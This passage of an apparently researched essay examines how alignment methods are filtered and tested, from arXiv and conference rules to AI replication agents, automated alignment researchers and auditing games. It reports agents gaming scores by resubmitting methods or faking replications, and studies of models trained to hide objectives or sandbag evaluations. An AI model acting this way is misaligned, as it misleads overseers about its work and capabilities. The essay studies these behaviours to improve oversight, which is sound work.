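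| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author, and an academic email address no longer suffices | Whether someone in the field will vouch for the author |
| May 2026 | Authors face a one-year ban if there is clear evidence that they left AI output unchecked | Whether the authors read their own paper |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person can submit two papers a month and have three active at once | How much the person submits |

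The first rule followed a flood of review articles, many of them machine-written, that arXiv described as little more than annotated bibliographies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, including those that propose alignment methods, but it holds back surveys comparing those methods until a journal or conference has accepted them. Good surveys help make a large literature manageable.

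The ban comes closest to testing a paper's contents. Typical grounds are references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, argues that readers can't trust anything in a paper whose authors missed such things. That seems right, but a paper with perfect references can still report only the best of 20 runs, and careless AI users can learn to check their references.

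Enforcement is also difficult. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) cites an estimate that papers posted on four preprint services in 2025 contained nearly 150,000 invented references. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, points out that arXiv's staff must judge each case and hear appeals. If they pursue only a few, the risk of punishment may be too low to deter anyone. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that detection tools take a lot of work to test and deploy, and soon go out of date as AI changes and authors adapt.

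The monthly cap applies regardless of a paper's quality. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. In a statement quoted by Gault, Dietterich defends the cap by arguing that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks.

Submissions still rose by 4.4% in October, the cap's first month, to about 42,000. Average monthly growth over the previous year was 3.7%, so the cap had no obvious effect on the total. But one month is too short to judge it, and submissions might have risen faster without it. STOC may have contributed to the increase of 1,789 papers, because its 1,665 submissions had to be submitted to arXiv by 2 November, though many would have been anyway, some of them earlier.

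Even if total submissions keep rising, the cap could help by spreading moderators' time over more submitters. Whether it does depends on how long ordinary papers wait and how many poor ones get through, which the submission count doesn't measure.

### Who bears the cost of the limits?

The endorsement rule could hurt newcomers most. An independent researcher, or a physicist moving into alignment, may not know anyone who can vouch for them, and these are the people Wentworth hopes to attract. arXiv can reply that finding one endorser is much easier than passing peer review, and that newcomers would also suffer without the rule if moderators took weeks to reach their papers. Nobody knows how many good papers the rule has kept out.

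The cap affects prolific authors, some of whom told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output. Someone who runs many small, careful experiments could reach the limit honestly, and would probably drop the papers on failed experiments first. They could instead combine small results in one paper, which might be easier to judge than several thin ones. But that would delay the early results, and a failed experiment in the appendix of another paper is hard to find.

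The limit also restricts people working alone more than large groups. It applies to the person who submits, so a large group can have different members submit its papers, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed when arXiv announced the policy. A company team with 20 members could post 40 papers a month.

The main complaint about the one-year ban is that it is too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, replies that the ban mainly targets paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, and that authors can appeal. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, but arXiv may then require their papers to pass peer review first. Sigurðsson says this restriction typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

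Conference submission limits have similar problems. ICLR 2027 allowed up to 20 submissions per author, but only one from an author who didn't supply an eligible reviewer. Arbuzov and colleagues object that such rules change how many papers arrive and who reviews them, but not how well anyone chooses between them. In their simulation, even the small 2023 conference gave a third of its places to papers that didn't merit them. Still, a rule that brings in reviewers along with papers at least addresses the main danger in the selection model, that each paper gets less scrutiny.

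### Five papers and a video

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, is trying stricter rules for 2027. Its organisers believe AI now lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. Each author can appear on at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, and both authors and reviewers can use AI if they disclose it.

The most unusual requirement is a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers needn't watch it, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The video tests whether the author understands the paper, which is useful for a conference where people have to give talks and answer questions. It doesn't test whether the paper is correct, since that doesn't depend on how well the author speaks. The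 rule could also hurt people who are nervous on camera or working in a second language, although the organisers say that production quality doesn't count and that authors can ask for exceptions.

Publishing the authors' names has a drawback too. The organisers want authors to stand behind their work, and names make conflicts of interest easier to spot, but reviewers are easily swayed by reputation. In a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, reviewers in finance received the same manuscript, co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only the laureate's name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. Most machine-learning conferences hide authors' names for this reason, though a reviewer who has already seen the preprint may know them anyway.

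The limit of five hasn't kept STOC small. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC's public list has 1,665. The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, have a survey open until January 2027 that asks their community about changes.

A video could be more useful for alignment methods if reviewers chose the questions. An author would reveal more by explaining how they picked the baseline's learning rate, and how many settings they tried for their own method, than by summarising the abstract. Reviewers would still have to trust the answers.

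### Forums and journals

Much discussion of alignment research takes place on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Readers can comment on a post within hours, and they often know the subject better than a randomly assigned conference reviewer. Each December, LessWrong's users review posts from the previous year and vote on which were most valuable. The delay helps because people may have tried the ideas by then. Researchers also post results there that conference reviewers might find unexciting, such as Google DeepMind's disappointing experiments with sparse autoencoders.

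But forum reviewers choose what to read, so a famous author's post may get 50 comments while an unknown author's gets none. Voters also share many assumptions, and a post can do well because it expresses what they already believe. Even a well-informed forum review is an opinion unless someone reruns an experiment or checks a derivation.

Journals can use narrower criteria than conferences do. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which accepts alignment work alongside other machine learning research, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, but doesn't require them to predict a paper's importance. Beygelzimer and colleagues raise a similar idea for NeurIPS, and their results give it some support, since the committees were least consistent when picking the most exciting papers. The drawback is that a sound but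 minor variant of DPO would pass, so readers would have more papers to choose from and would have to judge importance themselves.

A journal devoted to alignment could go further by choosing reviewers who know which baselines are strong and by requiring authors to release code. But its reviewers would come from a small community, and they would often know the authors or hope for money from the same funders. It would need a few outsiders, if only to question assumptions that insiders share.

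### A track for refutations

A conference rarely revisits a paper after accepting it, even if someone later shows that its main result is wrong. In 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish peer-reviewed challenges to earlier papers. They included an example submission, which critiques a paper that ICLR 2025 had selected for a talk.

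The proposal addresses the lack of incentive to check published work. Re-testing a method can take weeks and make enemies, and a critique published only as a blog post does little for a young researcher's career. A conference paper would give the critic formal credit and make the challenge easier to find. Of the filters considered so far, this would most directly test whether published claims are true.

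Critics can be wrong too. They can tune a method badly, just as its authors can tune a baseline badly, and a rival has a motive to do so. Reviewers would have to check the critique's settings and let the original authors reply, which would take time that conferences already lack.

A track that published only refutations would create its own selective reporting, because a team that got a bad result by chance could publish it while teams that confirmed the method could not. A better track would accept careful re-tests whatever they found, ideally by judging the plan before anyone knew the result. A developer choosing a safeguard needs successful replications at least as much as refutations. NeurIPS may be moving this way, since its 2026 website lists a "Call for Reproducibility" alongside its calls for papers.

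## Can AI systems sort and test the papers?

AI agents work faster than researchers and cost less, so they could in principle read the papers, pick out the better ones and rerun the experiments. So far they are useful for reading papers, unreliable at judging research ideas, and promising but inconsistent at replicating results. They have also begun to invent alignment methods, which adds to the number that need checking.

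### Reading thousands of papers

Language models produced the conference counts of safety papers by sorting titles and abstracts. In 2026 a former quantitative trader new to the field had Claude read whole papers. Claude first gathered about 350 safety papers from searches and existing lists. The newcomer then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety. Claude summarized each one and tagged it by subject. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers.

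The database easily answers some questions that ordinary search engines handle badly, such as which papers released a data set on a given topic. Its creator used it to find data for another project, but still thinks that most of the papers have little substance and that their volume makes good ones harder to find.

To be considered for the database, a paper has to cite three papers on the starting list, so work by people from other fields who don't know the usual literature is easily missed. Blog posts are mostly absent too, although much of the work on scheming and control appears there. The creator gives no error rate for Claude's summaries and advises against putting much weight on its scores for novelty and applicability.

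Even an accurate summary repeats the paper's own claims. If a method beat a badly tuned version of DPO, the summary will state that it beat DPO. A model may be more useful for extracting details that abstracts leave out, such as the number of seeds or the baseline's learning rate.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their ratings.

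At first, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence and 42% for those made with medium confidence. In the transcripts, researchers often disagreed about what would work or how much novelty and importance should count, but in 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal.

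Baig and colleagues therefore built their benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had rated at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. To estimate how well an expert would do, they sampled ratings from people who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the label. These ratings matched the label 77% of the time.

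The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others, including later models such as Claude Opus 5, scored as low as 41%, and none could be distinguished from guessing.

With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect on the scores. If a model's preferences were unrelated to the experts', its score would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, so 60% is slightly less than two standard deviations above chance. If all 19 models were like this and independent of one another, the best score would still be about 60% on average. The real uncertainty is larger because the same proposals appear in several pairs. Because of this uncertainty, a score somewhat below 50% doesn't show that a model's judgement is worse than chance.

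Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time, though both tests used the same 92 pairs. It did poorly when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right.

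In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Faults like these may be fairly easy to fix.

### What the expert labels establish

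The labels record what researchers thought of each proposal after about ten minutes, including discussion. Nobody carried out the projects, so a model's rating could be right even if it differed from the label. Three people set 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them set 38. A model could therefore score badly because its ratings didn't match these few people's taste, even if other good researchers would agree with its ratings.

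The 77% estimate covers only pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because one expert saw a large difference, so it doesn't measure how well experts can order arXiv papers in general. The experts' 53% agreement before discussion suggests that they would do much worse on ordinary cases. But a finished paper contains results, which give a reader more evidence than a proposal does.

Models show much better judgement when their experiments produce a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the baseline to reach the same score (95% confidence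 interval 1.15 to 4.37). Eight problems is a small sample, and the problems came with a measure of success already chosen, whereas someone comparing alignment papers often has to decide whether the measure itself is any good.

### AI reviewers at conferences

Most conference trials so far have used AI to help human reviewers. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected reviews for feedback from a language model, which pointed out vague or mistaken comments. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The trial didn't check whether reviewers became better at spotting false results. In a later trial at ICML, banning AI had almost no effect on decisions, which suggests that such help rarely changes which papers are accepted.

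Testing an AI reviewer's accuracy is difficult because its judgments are usually compared with other reviewers' opinions. One benchmark labels 1,099 research plans from ICLR submissions with the reviewers' soundness scores. This sample is much larger than TASTE's, but two reviews of the same ICLR paper correlate only weakly, and a model could match the average reviewer while missing the same badly tuned baselines that reviewers miss. If a conference used one model for every paper, its decisions might become more consistent, but no second committee would be there to notice what the model missed.

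### Rerunning the experiments

AI agents are getting better at running experiments from written descriptions, and experiments can settle questions that opinions can't. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a collection of 310 tasks made from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, the researchers delete one results figure from a paper, and an agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end chip to run the experiment and redraw the figure. Most of the original experiments were far bigger, so the agent usually has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

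They then trained an agent called Faraday, a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) that directs a much larger coding agent. An AI judge examined each attempt's code and log as well as its figure. By that judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. The science result is the better measure of its ability because Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks. Its average lead on the science tasks was a modest 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

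How much these scores mean depends on the judge. Falck and colleagues asked 20 people who had doctorates or were working towards them to rank some of the same attempts. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs of attempts in the same order (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
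| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the AI judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The AI judge's repeated judgments agreed with each other much more than with people's, so its scores are consistent but not necessarily right. People did not agree much with one another either. The researchers had picked tasks on which this judge disagreed most with a simpler AI judge, so agreement might be higher on typical tasks. In a separate check, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had already given Faraday a large lead in all 41.

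Some failed attempts had faults that also appear in the original literature. In one task, an agent had to show that a network could learn to produce regular pulses. GPT-5.5 nudged its network towards that behaviour, then selected a saved version that showed it. In another, the experiment was supposed to show an agent learning a library of skills, but Claude supplied the library by hand. An agent that knows which result the paper reports can find a way to produce it, and a careless judge would count that as a successful replication.

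Scores were lowest on recent papers and papers about language models, categories that cover nearly all alignment preprints. Falck and colleagues suspect that newer experiments are harder to scale down because they need more computing, and that models' training data contains less about them.

### What a failed replication means

Falck and colleagues warn against treating Faraday's failures as evidence that the original research was wrong. Faraday failed on several papers whose results they were confident in. A failure could come from a missing detail in the paper, too little computing power or an agent's mistake.

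Failed reproductions could still help a reader decide what to check next. Suppose that 34 of 100 reported gains are real, as in the earlier example of careful testing, and that an agent reproduces 70% of the real gains and 20% of the false ones. It would reproduce 37 gains, of which 64% are real. Of the other 63, 16% are real. A reader with little time should start with the 37, but anyone who dismissed the rest would miss ten real gains. The two reproduction rates are invented, and Replica can't provide measured ones because it doesn't include a set of papers known to be wrong.

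A successful replication can also be misleading. If a paper's baseline is weak, an agent that follows the paper's instructions will copy that baseline and get the same gain. To find out whether the method is better, the agent would have to tune the baseline or try different data. Falck and colleagues tested something closer to this with 20 invented tasks, each with a changed data set or claim. The AI judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, but nobody had compared the judge's judgments with people's on tasks of this kind.

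Other replication benchmarks give agents more help. In CORE-Bench, the agent receives the original code, gets it running and answers questions about the output. The best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 95%, after Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, corrected errors in the grading. PaperBench, released by OpenAI in April 2025, requires agents to rebuild the experiments of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent at the time earned 21% of the marks, but that score is too old to describe current models. Running an author's code is now routine for AI, which makes it easy to catch papers whose code doesn't produce their numbers, but deciding whether an experiment was a fair test remains harder.

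### AI agents that invent alignment methods

The same abilities let agents produce new methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents read the literature, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. They then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours, and also read one another's results.

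The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single one. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

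On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten problems. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, for the most part, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These checks are much stronger than those in a typical method paper. But an untrained model is easy to beat, and the results don't show that the agents' methods outperform the best published ones after equal tuning.

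Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The setup favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to think but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be expected to land about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

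Some agents deliberately relied on luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Human authors who rerun an experiment until it works do much the same thing, usually without leaving a log of the reruns.

The agents also mostly used familiar approaches. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. When Chen and colleagues made two agents propose more novel methods, benchmark scores held up or improved, but in the simulated conversations one of the resulting methods did much better than usual and the other did worse. Reading earlier papers may partly explain why the agents favored familiar approaches, but it also seems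 to have helped them. In a test on flattery, they closed 29.4% of the gap with their survey of earlier papers and 20.7% without it, though each version was run only once.

### Writing faster than judging

Each of the 1,601 methods came with a short paper explaining it. That is more than the 1,282 safety papers Silva counted at ten conferences in all of 2025. Under arXiv's monthly limit, one person would need almost 67 years to post all 1,601.

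For the ten problems in the study, this volume did little harm. Every method went through the same tests, so nobody had to read 1,601 papers to find a good method. That works only where people have agreed on how to measure success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research lack such agreement. Even AI systems that don't sabotage their research could make systematic errors in these parts that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers might then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't, which is more dangerous than knowing they had no solution.

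The selection model gives a sense of how little extra volume would help in such cases. If the judge's signal has a correlation of r with quality, the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

TASTE's figures of 60% for the best model and 77% for experts correspond to r of about 0.31 and 0.75. An expert choosing from 100 proposals would then pick one whose expected quality is 1.9 standard deviations above average. The model would need about a billion proposals to do as well. This calculation is a rough illustration, since it treats the experts' labels as true quality and the clearest pairs as typical. Still, it suggests that generating more ideas is a very poor substitute for judging them better.

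Adding more AI judges may not fix this if they make the same mistakes as the authors. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents that invented the methods and the monitors that approved them were both Claude Opus 4.8. But the study had one safeguard that human authors could copy. Each agent had to write its paper, including the full training recipe, before seeing any results, and could not change it afterwards. The failed attempts stayed on record beside the successful ones, so readers could see how many methods the agents had tried before finding the winner.

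## How can a researcher or funder find out whether a new method is better?

Few authors publish a log of their failed attempts, so researchers and funders need other ways to check a new method. Reading the paper for signs of a fair test takes minutes. Running a small comparison with the existing method takes a week or two and often costs only a few hundred dollars in computing. Getting outsiders to test the method on cases its authors have never seen can take months. The quicker checks should rule out most methods before anyone starts the slower, more expensive ones.

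### What to look for in the paper

| Sign | What can happen without it | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The authors tuned the baseline as thoroughly as the new method | The best and worst DPO settings were about 295 Elo points apart on one model | Strong, from optimizers, metric learning and preference training |
| Several seeds, with the spread between them | Scores on a 30-problem mathematics test moved by up to 15 points | Strong |
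| More than one model family and size | SimPO ranked last of five methods at three sizes and first at a fourth | Moderate, since the reversal depends on single runs in one family |
| A simple alternative with the same information | Prompting steered models better than any method that changed their internals | Strong in interpretability |
| A stated condition under which the method fails | Readers can't tell where to stop relying on it | Weak |

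This evidence is indirect because it shows how large an error can be when authors skip a precaution, but nobody seems to have checked whether papers with these signs do better in re-tests. The signs are therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than for accepting or rejecting a paper.

Some of them are also easy to fake. An author can write "we tuned all methods equally" without having done so, but a full list of the settings tried, with a score for each, is hard to invent. The scores from runs with different seeds are also worth checking. If five runs have exactly the same score, the seeds probably had no effect, as happened in Li's study.

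A limitations section is weak evidence of a paper's quality because almost every paper has one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study in which nine of ten alignment papers discussed their limitations openly. A specific prediction of where a method will fail is more useful, such as that a probe will miss half of harmful requests in languages absent from its training data. Other people can test such a prediction, and an author who makes one has probably looked for failures.

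### A small matched comparison

The next step is to compare the new method with the existing one on the task it would be used for. The test model should be close in size to the one that will use the method, since rankings can change with size. The tester should try the same number of settings for each method, pick the best setting for each on separate data, and then run those settings with new seeds on the final test. The comparison should also include the simplest plausible alternative, such as a prompt, a linear probe or plain supervised fine-tuning.

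It helps to write down, before testing, how large a gain would justify switching. Otherwise a tester who has spent two weeks on a method may find reasons to decide that a gain of half a point is enough.

Li's runs on small models cost about $3 each on average. If two methods varied between seeds as much as DPO did in the comparison of 20 losses, a tester would need about 20 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, costing roughly $120 in total. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 80 runs of each and cost under $500. Li ran each method only five times, so a follow-up with more runs of one promising variant could settle whether it is better, where the larger study could not. Li's published code makes such a test easier because its 51 training algorithms share everything except the loss, so adding a new one mostly means writing its loss function.

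Costs rise quickly with model size and thoroughness. Mahadik and colleagues' study of two DPO settings on models of up to 14 billion parameters would have cost about $35,000 at Li's hourly rate.

A small comparison also works only where someone can score the result. It can show whether a model solves more problems or refuses more harmful requests, but not whether an interpretability tool would uncover a model's hidden goal, because the tester doesn't know which models have one.

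### Planting a flaw to find

Auditing games avoid this problem. One team trains a flaw into a model, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can tell whether the second team's tools worked.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden goal was to please reward models by exploiting their mistakes. They first trained it on made-up documents about roughly 50 strange preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on all but five of these preferences and to conceal why. If the model also acted on the remaining five, it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the goal, according to *AuditBench*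 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and no team can play twice because it would already know the answer. An AI agent can play many times, since each run starts without any memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that won the same game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on other models.

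*AuditBench* has 56 models to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, into the same base model in four different ways. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
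|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a second AI model's help | 51.6% |
| These techniques without a second model | about 35% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

A technique could look useless or excellent depending on how the researchers set it up for the agent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but on one model they raised the agent's success rate from one run in 16 to eight in 16.

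How the models had learned their behaviour mattered as much as the tools. The easiest models were trained on documents describing the behaviour, with weaker training against confessing it. On these, the text technique with a second model raised the success rate from 40.2% to 86.6%. The hardest models were trained on examples of the behaviour, with stronger training against confessing it, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points. Researchers who tested a tool only on the first kind of model could accurately report a large gain that wouldn't appear on the second.

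### Could the auditor just have asked?

A tool can seem to reveal a planted flaw that a few well-chosen questions would have revealed anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate what a tool reveals from what questions alone would reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. They trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a confident but false explanation, and some without any explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

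When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that analyzed its internals. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact influences the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, gave no reliable benefit. This is a good reason to require that new methods be compared with a simple baseline that has the same information, even when the right answer is known.

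Part of the result may be due to how Zhong's team trained the models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the *Pando* models it examined had become worse at ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO, keeping the same hidden rules. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that the logit lens would beat a simple baseline on undamaged models, but it does mean a tool can fail a test because the test model is damaged.

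Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem when they rebuilt the Marks model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used a public Llama model and replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. Two prompting tricks that had exposed the original model's goal in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the new model. Marks helped build it, so this wasn't an independent replication, but it revealed a limit that the first game hadn't.

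### Testing against an opponent

At the UK government's AI Security Institute, one team trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of their abilities, and another tried to identify them. The institute's paper *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports on ten detection methods, none of them fully reliable. Linear probes worked fairly well at first, but they began to raise false alarms when the first team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time, but the same training also improved honest models, so the improvement didn't show which models had been sandbagging.

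These results came from tests against an opponent who could adapt, unlike an ordinary benchmark. Anyone commissioning an outside test of a detection method should ask for such an opponent. The method's developers should hand over their final code before the outside testers build the test models. Some of these models should be clean, to measure false alarms, and the flawed ones should have learned their flaws in several different ways. The test should also include a simple tool, with the same time and access as the new method.

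Even a careful game uses artificial flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find ones that arise naturally. A tool's failure in a game is therefore more informative than its success, especially if the planted flaw was easy to find.

Auditing games mainly test methods for finding problems, but researchers can also use planted flaws to test training methods. They train a model to misbehave in response to a secret trigger, apply the new safety training, and check whether the trigger still works.

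### Fifty retests out of a thousand papers

Nobody can test every paper this carefully, so it matters how much a limited number of tests can achieve. The selection model again has 1,000 papers with normally distributed true quality, but the selection signal is now poor, with a correlation of only 0.3 with quality. The top-ranked paper then has an expected quality of 0.3 × 3.24, or about 0.97 standard deviations above the mean.

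Now suppose that a funder retests the top 50 and keeps the one with the best result. The top 50 average about 2.06 on the signal, so their average quality is 0.3 × 2.06, or 0.62. Such a weak signal hardly narrows down the quality of any one paper, and the 50 still differ from one another with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95. Each retest adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the spread in quality across all papers. The results therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.95² + 0.5²), or 1.08, and a correlation with quality of 0.95 / 1.08, or 0.89. The expected highest of 50 draws, E(50), is 2.25, so

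expected quality of the winner = 0.62 + 0.95 × 0.89 × 2.25 ≈ 2.5

| Papers retested | Expected quality of the one chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Top 5 | 1.8 |
| Top 10 | 2.1 |
| Top 20 | 2.3 |
| Top 50 | 2.5 |
| Top 100 | 2.7 |
| All 1,000 | 2.9 |

The first ten retests provide most of the benefit. Retesting 50 papers picked at random would give about 2.0, twice the result of trusting the signal alone. Even a funder who can't tell which papers are promising would therefore gain from retesting some.

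The retests have to be fairly accurate. In Li's comparison, the average of five DPO runs had a standard error of about one point, so the assumed error of 0.5 would fit methods whose true scores have a standard deviation of about two points. If the error were as large as the spread in quality, the winner's expected quality would fall to 2.1. The calculation also assumes that a retest doesn't repeat the paper's mistakes. If both use a benchmark that mostly measures general ability, the funder will pick the method that is best for general ability rather than for alignment.

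The winner's retest result would average about 3.0, half a standard deviation above its real quality, so it needs one more run with new seeds, just as the best of 20 settings does.

### What would 50 retests cost?

If each retest takes a researcher two weeks and $200 of computing, and a researcher costs $150,000 a year, fifty retests would take one person about two years and cost roughly $300,000. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. The fifty retests would therefore cost less than one average grant for new work. Retests that need large models or teams of human attackers would cost much more.

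If that grant paid for ten new methods of ordinary quality, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and someone would still have to recognise it. On these assumptions, the retests are a better use of the money.

A funder still has reasons to pay for new work. Going from 50 retests to 100 doubles the cost and adds less than 0.2 standard deviations. Once a funder has found the best existing method, only new methods can improve on it. Some areas, such as control, also have hardly any papers to retest. A standard deviation can also be a very small improvement in practice. If 20 variants of DPO are nearly equal, finding the best of them is hardly worth $300,000.

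### What do the main funders ask for?

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is probably the most important philanthropic funder of this work. In the conference tracker, 120 safety papers credit it, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in 2025, in grants that typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary.

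None of the call's 21 research areas is replication, but several involve testing other people's methods. Open Philanthropy was especially keen on stress tests of current alignment techniques and on exercises in which one team tries to break another's safeguards. It also wanted interpretability benchmarks, noting that interpretability methods had seldom outperformed methods that don't look inside the model. Someone who wanted to retest 50 interpretability tools could probably have made a good case for funding under that heading. In a separate call on evaluations, Open Philanthropy required new benchmarks to measure what they are supposed to measure. Many of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined might not have met that requirement.

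The Alignment Project, which AISI runs with companies, charities and other governments, is more clearly aimed at new ideas. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications in the first round, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 were funded. The funded projects share £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. A careful replication could do well on four of these criteria but would be hard to justify as innovative.

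UK AISI offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project through its smaller Challenge Fund and asks applicants for research that wouldn't happen without the money. Replications should easily meet that condition, since universities and conferences give people little reason to do them.

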